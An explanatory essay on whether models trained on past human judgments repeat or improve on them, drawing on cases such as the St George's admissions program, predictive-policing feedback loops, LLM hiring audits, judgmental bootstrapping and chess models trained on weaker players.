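# Learning from past human judgments and the participatory alternative: can a record of decisions show how a system should improve?

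## What is the claim about training on past judgments?

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples instead of written rules. Institutions use such programs to help decide which defendants wait for trial in jail, which calls to a child protection agency need following up, and which job applicants get an interview. The examples are very often historical judgments, which are records of what people doing the same work decided before.

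Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, argued that records of past judgments are a weak foundation for a system. They said these records preserve old mistakes and leave out what people know about how things could be better. They proposed involving stakeholders early, meaning the people who will use a system and the people its results will affect. The strength of their argument depends a good deal on what the records contain.

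### From examples to predictions

Hiring is a good example of this. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms. That figure probably includes simple filters that check a résumé against a list of requirements. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) cites a 2020 industry survey which found that 41% of US firms used algorithms to predict how well a worker would fit.

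Li and colleagues studied one large American company, using 88,666 applications from January 2016 to April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting, financial analysis and data science. At the application stage, the firm's recruiters read what each person had submitted online, without meeting them, and turned down about 95%.

Each application is a case. The facts about it given to the computer are its features, such as degrees, field of study, past employers, and whether the applicant had a referral. The label is the answer attached to the case, such as "interviewed" or "not interviewed". Training means searching for a rule that predicts the label from the features. In a simple model, the rule gives each feature a weight and adds up the weighted features to get a score. The training program adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. This is called supervised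 learning. As far as Li and colleagues could find out, most commercial hiring algorithms work this way.

"As well as they can" needs a measure. Roth (2023), in slides introducing the subject, defines the error of a rule h as the probability that it gets a new case wrong:

err(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y]

Here x stands for the features of a case, h(x) for the rule's prediction and y for the label. Nobody can calculate this number directly, because nobody has all the future cases. The training program instead calculates the share of past cases that the rule gets wrong, and makes that share as small as possible. However, a table listing every past applicant with her label would make no errors on the old cases but be useless for the next applicant, because, as Roth points out, it has only memorised. The usual safeguard is to test a model on cases it was not trained on. Li and colleagues started with 48,719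 applications from 2016 and 2017, then looked at how their models would have chosen among 39,947 later ones.

A low error rate can still be misleading. The firm interviewed only about 5% of applicants, so a rule that rejected everyone would match the recruiters' decisions about 95% of the time. Screening models therefore tend to give each applicant a score, and someone picks the cut-off.

Error here means disagreement with the label, and the training program has no way to distinguish good labels from bad ones. If a recruiter wrongly rejected a strong applicant, a model that also rejects her is counted as correct.

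### Three kinds of label

A decision label records what somebody decided. Li and colleagues trained one model on such labels to estimate how likely the firm's recruiters were to select a given applicant for an interview. Even a perfect version would predict only whom the recruiters would have invited, so the firm would still not know whether they had chosen well.

An outcome label records what happened after the decision. The main models in the same study predict whether the firm would hire an applicant if it interviewed her. The hiring outcome is a better test of a screening decision, because by then other people have assessed the applicant for longer and more closely. Job performance would be better still, but Li and colleagues had ratings and promotions for only a small subset of the people hired.

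Decisions and outcomes are also hard to separate. A hire is an outcome for the recruiter who screened the applicant, but mostly another decision for the team that interviewed her and voted on an offer. Li and colleagues acknowledge this. They define a high-quality applicant as one who meets the firm's own criteria, "whatever that may be", and accepts the job.

A label can also be an answer given on request. Developers often ask people, called annotators, to label cases. A firm might show old résumés to a panel of managers, for example. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that answers to factual questions about an object differed from judgments on whether the object broke a rule based on those same facts. According to MIT's report on the study, the gap was 8% for images judged against a dress code and 20% for images of dogs, with the factual question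 producing more apparent violations. They also found that factual answers make faulty training data for a model that has to judge violations. In hiring, "Does this applicant have experience of leading a team?" and "Should we interview this applicant?" may likewise yield different labels, and so different models.

Real systems can mix these kinds. Bommasani and colleagues studied pymetrics, a vendor that scored applicants on how they played online games. For each job, the vendor trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 people who already held that job from that of random profiles in its database. The label "current employee" is partly a decision, since the employer chose these people when hiring and again when picking examples for the model, and partly an outcome, since they stayed. It doesn't show whether the people the employer turned down would have done as well.

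### What the 2018 paper claims

Zhu and colleagues object that the common methods "rely largely on historical human judgments", and that what is missing from these is "human insights into how the world can be improved in the future". Later in the paper they add that using history in this way "runs the risk of reinforcing and repeating historical mistakes", and that a single prediction target often cannot cover the many factors in a real problem. Zhu and Terveen had given the same reasons in a shorter workshop paper, *Value Sensitive Algorithm Design*. These are separate claims, and it is worth giving each a name:

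- Repetition: a model trained on past judgments repeats their mistakes and prejudices.
- Missing insight: past judgments do not contain what people know about how things could be better.
- Narrow target: one predicted quantity cannot stand for everything that matters in a decision.

(The published paper also complains that designers engage too little with the people concerned, and cites studies in which experts and laypeople resisted algorithms that predicted better than humans do. That is a point about how people receive a system. The three claims here are about what goes into it.)

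Repetition is the most familiar of the three, and the one where the kind of label matters most. The paper is a little loose about labels, and its phrase "historical human judgments" fits some of the systems that Zhu and colleagues have in mind much better than others. Their list of typical prediction targets includes whether a defendant will commit a crime if released, whether a child will be removed from home, and whether a job applicant will get or accept an offer and stay for a long time. The removal of a child is a decision, a crime is an outcome, and the hiring target is some of each. As an example of prejudice in the data, they cite evidence that algorithms for predicting reoffending wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. But such algorithms usually learn from later arrests, not from what judges decided. Arrest is a proxy, a measurable quantity used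 in place of the one that matters. It may well carry the prejudices of policing, but an algorithm that learns those prejudices from arrest records is not copying judges' decisions.

The claim about missing insight is more distinctive, and it does not depend on anyone having made a mistake. Suppose the recruiters at the firm Li and colleagues studied had been flawless, so that every applicant they rejected would have failed the interview. A model trained on their decisions would have no errors to repeat, but the firm could still be asking for the wrong degree. Perhaps a month of training would turn many rejected applicants into excellent analysts, or perhaps the interview rewards a skill that the job hardly uses. If the firm never tried anything else, its records do not show what would have happened.

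A bad record can still be informative. If recruiters differ in how they choose, and somebody later measures how their picks turned out, the files may show which way of choosing works better. So Zhu and colleagues make a strong claim when they say that past judgments in general "do not contain" insight into improvement, and they offer little argument for it.

The two problems need different repairs. To counter repetition, computer scientists alter the training data, constrain the model while it learns, or adjust its predictions afterwards. Zhu and colleagues review these methods and doubt that they meet the needs of real organisations, citing interviews with 27 public-sector practitioners in five countries. The methods do at least address repetition, but they cannot add an insight that is missing from the data, so it has to come from somewhere else.

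The prediction target may be too narrow. An employer may want people who are skilled, who stay, who help their colleagues and who bring something the team lacks. A model that predicts only who stays can be very accurate and still serve the employer badly. Zhu and Terveen add that the target may be an unreliable proxy for something hard to observe, such as severe maltreatment of a child. This is a slightly different fault, because a bad proxy mismeasures the thing of interest, while a narrow target may measure one thing well and leave out the rest. Predicting several things would help, but somebody would have to decide how much each should count.

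Versions of the argument are older than 2018. In *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), Birhane takes up a well-known one from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who argues that machine learning codifies the past and cannot invent the future, because that takes a moral imagination only humans have. Zhu and colleagues don't need such a strong claim about what machines can ever do. Their argument is about what a certain kind of data contains, so it could be true even if some machine had moral imagination.

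Friedman, Kahn and Borning point out in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* that facts do not logically entail values. If recruiters preferred graduates of certain colleges, it does not follow that they were right to. The same reasoning applies to the proposed remedy, since the fact that applicants want a say in how a firm screens them does not by itself show that they should have one. Friedman and colleagues do hold that values depend substantively on people's interests and desires. That gives designers a reason to ask people what these are, but it does not make every answer a good guide to what a system should do.

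### The proposed alternative

Zhu and colleagues build on two older traditions. One is participatory design, in which the people a technology will affect help to design it. Muller recounts in *Participatory Design* that it began within the Scandinavian workplace democracy movement, where university researchers allied with organised labour. *Bringing Design to Software* describes it as designing with the user instead of for the user.

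Value-sensitive design, which dates from the 1990s, aims to account for human values throughout the design of a technology. A value here is whatever a person or group considers important in life. Designers identify which values are at stake and for whom, study the people concerned, and use what they learn to examine or build the technology. Friedman and colleagues insist on considering indirect stakeholders as well as direct ones, which in hiring means both the applicant who never sees her score and the recruiter who reads it.

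The 2018 paper adapts these ideas to algorithms in a five-step procedure that starts with finding out what stakeholders want and ends with measuring how the finished system affects them. Zhu and colleagues think it works best for problems without a clear right answer to check against, and they include hiring, reoffending and child maltreatment among these. They tried it on a tool that suggests new members to groups of Wikipedia editors.

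The argument depends partly on evidence about whether models repeat the errors of the people they learn from or can outdo them, and about how much a record of decisions can reveal about improvement. The participatory alternative relies on stakeholders to supply whatever the record lacks, but better outcome data or a deliberate experiment might supply it in some cases. The argument also depends on whether the alternative works. Zhu and colleagues would judge a system by whether stakeholders accept it, whether it solves their problem accurately and whether its effects on them are good. They concede that their method may take more time and effort because it involves people throughout, so it should be compared with what the same effort would achieve if it went into better data.

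## How does a model trained on past decisions come to repeat them?

The claim about repetition rests on what training does with labels. Suppose a college has records of 100 past applicants with identical features, and its panel interviewed 70 of them. A model cannot tell these people apart, so it has to give them all the same score, s. If an interview counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, and the training program measures error as the squared distance between score and label, the average error for the 100 is

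0.7(1 − s)² + 0.3s²

This is smallest when s = 0.7. The same reasoning applies to every other combination of features, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, the best score for an applicant with features x is

s(x) = Pr[the panel said yes | x]

The model learns how likely past decision-makers were to accept a given kind of person, but the formula does not include whether those decisions were right.

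### An invented example

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to the college, all with the same grades and equally able to do the course. The panel interviews 80% of group A and 40% of group B. A model trained on these decisions, with group as an input, gives every A applicant a 0.8 probability of being interviewed and every B applicant a 0.4 probability.

Deleting the group column removes the difference if grades are the only feature left, because everybody then scores 0.6. But suppose the form also includes an address, and 900 of the A applicants live in the north of the city and 100 in the south, while 100 of the B applicants live in the north and 900 in the south. The panel interviewed 760 of the 1,000 northerners (720 from A and 40 from B) and 440 of the 1,000 southerners (80 from A and 360 from B), so the model gives northerners 0.76 and southerners 0.44. Address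 has no connection with ability here, but it predicts the panel's decisions because it reveals the group.

If the college now interviews everyone who scores above 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Who decides | Group A interviewed | Group B interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| The panel | 80% | 40% |
| Model with grades and group | 100% | 0% |
| Model with grades only | 100% | 100% |
| Model with grades and address | 90% | 10% |

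The model that uses addresses has no group column, but it still treats the groups more unequally than the panel did because it applies a fixed cut-off. Under the panel, B applicants had a lower chance of an interview, but 400 of them got one. With a fixed cut-off, that lower chance means a refusal every time.

Even if the college also deleted addresses, real application forms would still list schools, surnames and hobbies, and several weak clues together can reveal an applicant's group about as well as one strong clue. Some of these clues also carry information about ability, so deleting all of them makes the model worse at assessing applicants.

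### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s, Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean and an admissions assessor at a London medical school, did something close to this by hand. He studied how he and his colleagues screened applications and wrote a program to imitate them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the assessors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone, and about 70% of the rest received an offer, so the first reading decided most cases. Franglen mainly wanted to save work, but he also hoped to remove inconsistencies between assessors.

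The medical editorial *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) reports that Franglen modified the program until, by 1979, it had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The national application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from surname and place of birth.

Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, came across the program in November 1986 when he walked past an office where an administrator was using it. Collier recalls on his blog that he asked the administrator to enter one applicant as a white man, which gave a score of 19. The same applicant entered as a non-white woman scored 37, and the higher score meant rejection. The 18-point gap fits the penalties reported by IEEE Spectrum, 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three for being a woman. Franglen then came in. Collier told him the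 program was illegal, and Franglen answered that it used to be worse. The administrator had raised the problem two years earlier, and his manager had told him to keep it confidential.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced the law on racial discrimination. The commission published its findings on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven (Hansard, 1988). As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. The school scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had turned down.

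Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reproduced the prejudice the selectors already had. The school's test in 1979 could not have revealed this, because it used the panel's own gradings as the standard, and an accurate copy of a prejudiced panel does well on such a test. The test was also insensitive to the penalties. Sixty applicants are 3% of 2,000, so a version without the penalties might have matched the panel almost as closely. A program does remove the inconsistency that comes from different assessors reading different forms, but at St George's that meant every applicant with a foreign name got the penalty, including those whom a fairer assessor might have let through.

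The bias took years to come out, partly because the school looked good from outside. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, explains that many applicants whom the program had marked down got good exam results and came in through clearing, the late round in which universities fill empty places. Of the non-white students, 37% entered that way, compared with 11% of white students. Anyone who checked only the make-up of the student body would have missed the program's bias at the first stage.

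### Hiring, then and now

Franglen wrote the penalties into his program, where anyone who read it could find them, whereas Amazon's models got their weights from training. Dastin (2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*) reported, citing five unnamed people, that an Amazon team began building résumé-scoring programs in 2014. The team made 500 models for different jobs and places, using some 50,000 terms from past résumés. These résumés spanned ten years and came mostly from men. The models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

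Amazon edited the programs to ignore the terms it had found, but this could not guarantee that other terms would not have the same effect, as the address did in the invented example. It had dropped the project by early 2017. The case is weaker evidence that models repeat past decisions than its fame suggests, because Dastin does not report what label the models were trained to predict. If they learned from who had applied rather than whom the recruiters picked, they reproduced a lopsided pool of applicants more than anybody's prejudice. The recommendations were also generally poor, and at times close to random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

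Employers can now hand résumés to a large language model, a system that learns to predict text from a huge amount of human writing. Its developers then train it further on curated examples of good answers, a stage called post-training. Researchers audit these models much as Collier did, by changing one entry and running the same applicant again. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented applicants for real American job adverts. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, one typical of Black Americans and the other of white Americans. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, called back applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap an earlier field experiment had found among large US employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to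 3.01 points, although two of those nine results are no longer significant after a correction for testing so many models.

The old pattern shows up in only one model, so the break between 2023 and later years rests on that model. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) offers better evidence on the cause because it compares ten models before and after post-training. Post-training raised the advantage of women and of Black candidates about fivefold and more than doubled the penalty for disabled candidates. Across the study's 20 post-trained models, Black candidates did 9% better than equally qualified white ones, whereas human employers in past experiments gave them 32% fewer positive responses. Disabled candidates did 6% worse with the models and 41% worse with human employers. Before post-training the effects were small, but the models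 also barely responded to qualifications, so they were hardly selecting at all.

Language models do not, on average, copy employers' past decisions, which limits the claim about repetition. There is little reason to expect them to, since nobody fitted them to a set of hiring decisions. They seem instead to follow the human judgments in their post-training examples. Wang and colleagues examined the safety portion of this data for Olmo 3, whose training data is public, and found that passages arguing for the equality of disabled people were 40% rarer than similar passages about race. This fits the pattern in the models' choices but doesn't prove that the data caused it.

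The direction of the bias also varies. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive wording in a job advert led models to favour non-white candidates, while mentioning "cultural fit" had the opposite effect. The most balanced model in *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) still had a female callback rate of only 41.0% on 332,044 Indian job adverts. An employer that trains such a model further on its own past decisions would again teach it to repeat them.

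### When the model writes its own training data

A model that repeats old decisions also helps produce the next set of records. If St George's had tuned a second program on its selections from 1982 to 1986, that program would have been imitating Franglen's first one. The best-known work on this feedback loop concerns software that forecasts where crime will happen. Police patrol the places it forecasts and record offences there that they would have missed elsewhere. Those records are then used in the next forecast.

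Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran an algorithm published by the company PredPol on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. Drug use, which they estimated from a national health survey, was fairly even across the city, but two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes, but it would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to its data each day, the forecasts concentrated more and more on the places already picked.

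Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved why this happens, using an urn of coloured balls. There are two neighbourhoods, A and B, and one officer. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the neighbourhood of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn and a crime rate of λ_A in neighbourhood A, the chance of adding an A ball on a given day is

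[n_A / (n_A + n_B)] × λ_A

The number of A balls therefore both records past crime and affects where the officer looks. Suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. Each B ball in the urn then leads to new B balls 1.1 times as fast as each A ball leads to new A balls, and the difference compounds. In the long run the officer goes only to B. If the two rates are equal, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls, and the data never show that the neighbourhoods have the same crime rate.

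In a simulation using Oakland's numbers, the busiest area was paired with the second busiest and should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it ended up with all of them. Adding crimes that residents report reduced the error but did not remove it. Ensign and colleagues found that the program can correct the error by discarding some of the incidents police discover. If police spend 90% of their days in A, the program discards 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. Equal crime in the two areas then counts equally, and the simulated patrols moved to the right shares. This repair may not work if police look harder in some places, because it assumes that they find crime at its true rate wherever they go.

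It is less clear how much of this happens in practice. The Markup (2021) points out that Lum and Isaac used none of PredPol's actual predictions, and PredPol did not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the argument applies to any police records that cover some places better than others. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions, where officers followed the algorithm's map on some days and a human analyst's on others. The shares of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between the two sets of days.

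Brantingham and Mohler had helped to develop the algorithm, but the trial is the only one of these studies with real patrols. It used burglaries and car thefts, which police mostly learn about from victims rather than from patrols, so the feedback loop was weaker. It also compared the software with analysts who may have had the same biases. The trial therefore shows that the software added no detectable bias to arrests, but the software could still have repeated an existing one.

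### The lock-in hypothesis

The policing loop changes the records but doesn't have to change the people who make them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider a loop that also changes people's beliefs. Language models learn from what people think, people take advice from the models, and developers train the next models on what those people now think. Qiu and colleagues propose that this will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change.

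Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each user takes noisy measurements. In every round the AI combines the users' beliefs and announces the result, and the users combine that with their own measurements. The trouble is that they treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs. They count the same evidence twice, and the next round counts it again. If λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the AI's, the group has no chance of converging on the truth when

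(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, having both weights above 0.1 is enough to cross the threshold. Below it, the fresh measurements outweigh the feedback loop and everyone reaches the right answer. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how far these would counteract the loop.

The study also included a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played people with opinions taken from Reddit debates, and another copy played the adviser. On all four topics, the opinions bunched together near one end of the scale. This is the weakest part of the study, because language models may converge for reasons unrelated to a feedback loop. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), simulated agents lost 44% of the variance in their opinions when they ran alone, compared with 70–86% in groups.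 *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people who read Reddit comments. The models changed position more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts. People may also resist convergence better than models do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on rewriting stories in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups of people and AI kept a better balance.

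The third part of the study uses 837,989 real conversations from a public site that gave access to ChatGPT. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the users' concepts were, mainly on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a more telling test, they checked whether the trend bent downwards when a new version of the model replaced an old one, and on the main measure it did at all three dates with usable data. Among the heaviest users, all six measures of diversity pointed down after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

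Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occur. They may occur because a new version leads people to use the site for different things. Even if people really are writing about a narrower range of topics, that doesn't mean a false belief has taken hold.

One step in this process has firmer evidence. In experiments with 1,401 people, Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that interacting with a biased AI made people's own judgments more biased, more so than interacting with other people did. Whether such effects add up across a population probably depends on how developers build the feedback loop. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model of writing habits. In that model, one shared system that keeps learning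 from its users' output leaves the least variety in the long run, and a system personalised to each writer leaves the most. Qiu and colleagues doubt that personalising helps, since each user would then get a small echo chamber instead of sharing a large one. Both could be right, because people can keep differing from one another while each becomes more confident in a mistake.

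## Can a model of human judges do better than the judges?

In many tests it can, and this is the best evidence against the claim that models trained on past judgments repeat the judges' mistakes. People's errors are a mixture of noise and bias. Noise varies from judgment to judgment, as when a tired assessor turns down an applicant she would have accepted the day before. Bias goes in the same direction each time, like the penalty for foreign names at St George's. A model learns how its judges usually treat each kind of case, so it tends to reproduce their bias without their noise. If most of their mistakes come from noise, the model should be more accurate than they are.

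Expert judgments can be very noisy. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) used photographs of the eye that doctors had graded for diabetic damage on a five-point scale. Different doctors gave the same photograph the same grade only 55.4% of the time. A doctor grading a photograph a second time repeated the first grade only 70.7% of the time.

### Goldberg's psychologists

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) looked for a way to help people who seldom find out whether their judgments were right. One of his examples is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who has to judge from a phone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide. With good records of what callers went on to do, a statistician could fit a formula to those outcomes. Where such records are missing, Goldberg proposed fitting a formula to the psychologist's own judgments and using it in place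 of the psychologist.

To test this, he needed a task with known answers. Paul Meehl, another psychologist, had collected the test results of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis (then the usual term for milder conditions such as anxiety) and had filled in a long personality questionnaire that produced 11 scores. Meehl had also asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate each patient from these scores on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

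Goldberg fitted a linear model, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to each psychologist's ratings without using the diagnoses. He then compared the ratings and the models' outputs with the diagnoses, measuring accuracy as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The typical psychologist reached 0.28 and the typical model 0.31.

The difference was small, but 86% of the models outperformed the psychologist they imitated. The advantage also held for new patients. When Goldberg fitted the models to half of the patients and tested them on the other half, 86% again outperformed their psychologist. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the patients, 72% did.

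An equation from earlier research on judgment, called the lens model equation, explains where the gain comes from. It splits a judge's accuracy, r_a, into parts:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

- R_e is the accuracy of the best possible linear formula, the one fitted to the diagnoses themselves. Here it is 0.46.
- R_s is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the judge's own linear model. It measures how consistently the judge sticks to one formula, and averages 0.77.
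- G is the correlation between the predictions of the judge's model and those of the best formula. It measures how well the judge weights the scores, and averages 0.68.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. If it is positive, the judge is picking up real patterns that a weighted sum cannot express. It averages 0.08.

With these averages, the first term is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24 and the second is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05. They add up to 0.29, which differs from the measured 0.28 only because of rounding and averaging.

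A model applies its formula in the same way every time, so its R_s is 1. The second term then disappears, and the model's accuracy is simply

r_m = G R_e = 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31

When the model replaces the judge, perfect consistency adds 0.31 × (1 − 0.77), or about 0.072, to accuracy. Losing whatever the judge noticed beyond the formula subtracts about 0.045, so the net gain is roughly 0.03.

Goldberg also averaged the ratings that all 29 psychologists gave each patient, and this average reached 0.35. A model fitted to the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already cancelled most of the random errors and raised R_s to 0.89, so modelling gained only about 0.036 from added consistency. The average also had more of the skill that a linear model leaves out, with C at 0.13, and losing that skill took away about 0.052. An institution that can get several independent opinions on each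 case would do better to average them than to model one person, although Goldberg points out that this takes a lot of expert time.

The psychologists were 0.18 short of the best formula, and removing noise by modelling them recovered only 0.03 of that. The other 0.15 remained because the psychologists weighted the scores wrongly and the models used the same weights. The psychologists seem to have had most of these weighting errors in common. If each had gone wrong in a different way, averaging should have brought G close to 1, but averaging only raised G from 0.68 to 0.72. Goldberg quotes a warning from a 1965 book by Cronbach and Gleser that a model will reproduce any misconceptions its judges share.

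### How little the weights matter

Goldberg thought that a model works by extracting the judge's policy and dropping the lapses. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked whether the policy was worth extracting. For each of five prediction tasks, he and a colleague, Corrigan, built 10,000 models with random weights. They put all the measurements on a common scale and decided beforehand only whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Better school grades, for example, always raised it. They also tried giving every measurement the same weight. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the right answers.

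| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Postgraduates' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Staff ratings of Oregon postgraduates | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
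| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The models beat the judges on all five tasks, but random weights did about as well as the judges' weights, and equal weights did better every time. Weighted sums of the same measurements tend to give similar results. If X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. So almost any consistent formula works, as long as it includes the right measurements and gives each one a weight with the correct sign.

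This reflects badly on human judgment and not very well on imitation, since a college could have outperformed its models by ignoring how the judges weighted things. The judges did contribute knowledge of what to look at. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They scored several features of each sample and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their feature scores did predict survival. Human insight entered that formula before any training, when somebody decided which features to record. Zhu and colleagues want to involve stakeholders at close to that stage.

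Later research supports the basic finding, but the effect looks modest. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, including medical diagnosis, weather forecasting and predicting share prices. The model beat the judges on 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, which is small enough that there may be no real gain for experts.

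### A majority vote at the chessboard

Neural networks can outdo the people they learn from in a similar way. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on records of games from the chess website Lichess, where a player's rating goes up with wins. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from those up to 1300 and a third from those up to 1500. The models were given the written list of moves, without a picture of the board or the rules, and learned to predict what came next. A trained model gives each possible move a probability that reflects how often players choose it in similar positions.

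The simplest way to play from these probabilities is to pick moves at random in proportion to them, so that a move with a probability of 30% gets played 30% of the time. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model which imitates people in this way cannot beat the best of them. Suppose there are k players, all equally likely to face any position, and f_i stands for how player i chooses moves. A perfect imitator learns their average, f̄. If R measures how good someone's moves are on average, then

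R(f̄) = (1/k) [R(f_1) + … + R(f_k)] ≤ max R(f_i)

The imitator's quality is the average of the players' qualities, and an average is never higher than the highest number in it.

A setting called temperature changes this. If a move has probability q, the model plays it with a new probability proportional to exp(q/τ), where τ is the temperature. If one move has a probability of 0.4 and another 0.1, the model plays the first about 20 times as often as the second at a temperature of 0.1, and practically always plays the first at 0.001. Always choosing the most popular move amounts to a vote among the players. If 40% of them find the one good move in a position and the other 60% are split evenly between six blunders, plain imitation finds the good move 40% of the time, but the vote finds it every time because each blunder gets only 10%.

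At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. They surpassed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, which is consistent with the proof. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. A weak player may play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one bad move, and the vote removes many of those moves.

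The model trained on players up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were not varied enough. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1500-rated player is not just a 2000-rated player who slips. In positions common enough to compare, players' choices varied less in the games with the higher rating ceiling. This explanation came after the results and rests on three models, but it fits the small gains for experts in Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures. Skilled people's decisions contain less noise to remove, and they may all lack the knowledge that separates them from even better people.

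If errors are random, a vote can give the right answer even when many of the votes are wrong. Guan and colleagues trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits and deliberately mislabeled some of its training images. The network misread 1.01% of new digits when all the labels were correct, 2.29% when half were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong. Even with 80% wrong, the right answer was still the most common label, because 20% of the images of a seven were labeled "seven" and each of the nine wrong digits appeared on only about 9%.

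### Specialists and combined knowledge

Zhang and colleagues' proof assumes that every expert is equally likely to deal with every case. Dropping this assumption makes other kinds of improvement possible. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classifies these as selection and generalisation, alongside the removal of random errors, which it calls denoising.

Selection depends on people giving their views mostly on subjects they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each always right about their own subject and always wrong about the other's. Each would get half the questions right on a test split evenly between law and medicine. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the material on law and the doctor 90% of the material on medicine, a model that simply imitated what they wrote would get 90% right.

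Generalisation means combining facts when no single person knows them all. One person may know who founded a company and another may know where that woman was born, but neither knows where the company's founder was born.

Abreu and colleagues tested denoising, selection and generalisation with invented facts and simulated experts. For denoising, 100 experts each had a random 20% of the facts right, and a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. For selection, each expert knew at most a tenth of the facts but wrote mainly about those, and with enough experts the model's accuracy was close to perfect. Generalisation was harder, and the model correctly answered 34% of the questions that needed facts from two different experts, against 20% for a simple guessing rule. It got over 60% right when it wrote out the intermediate step.

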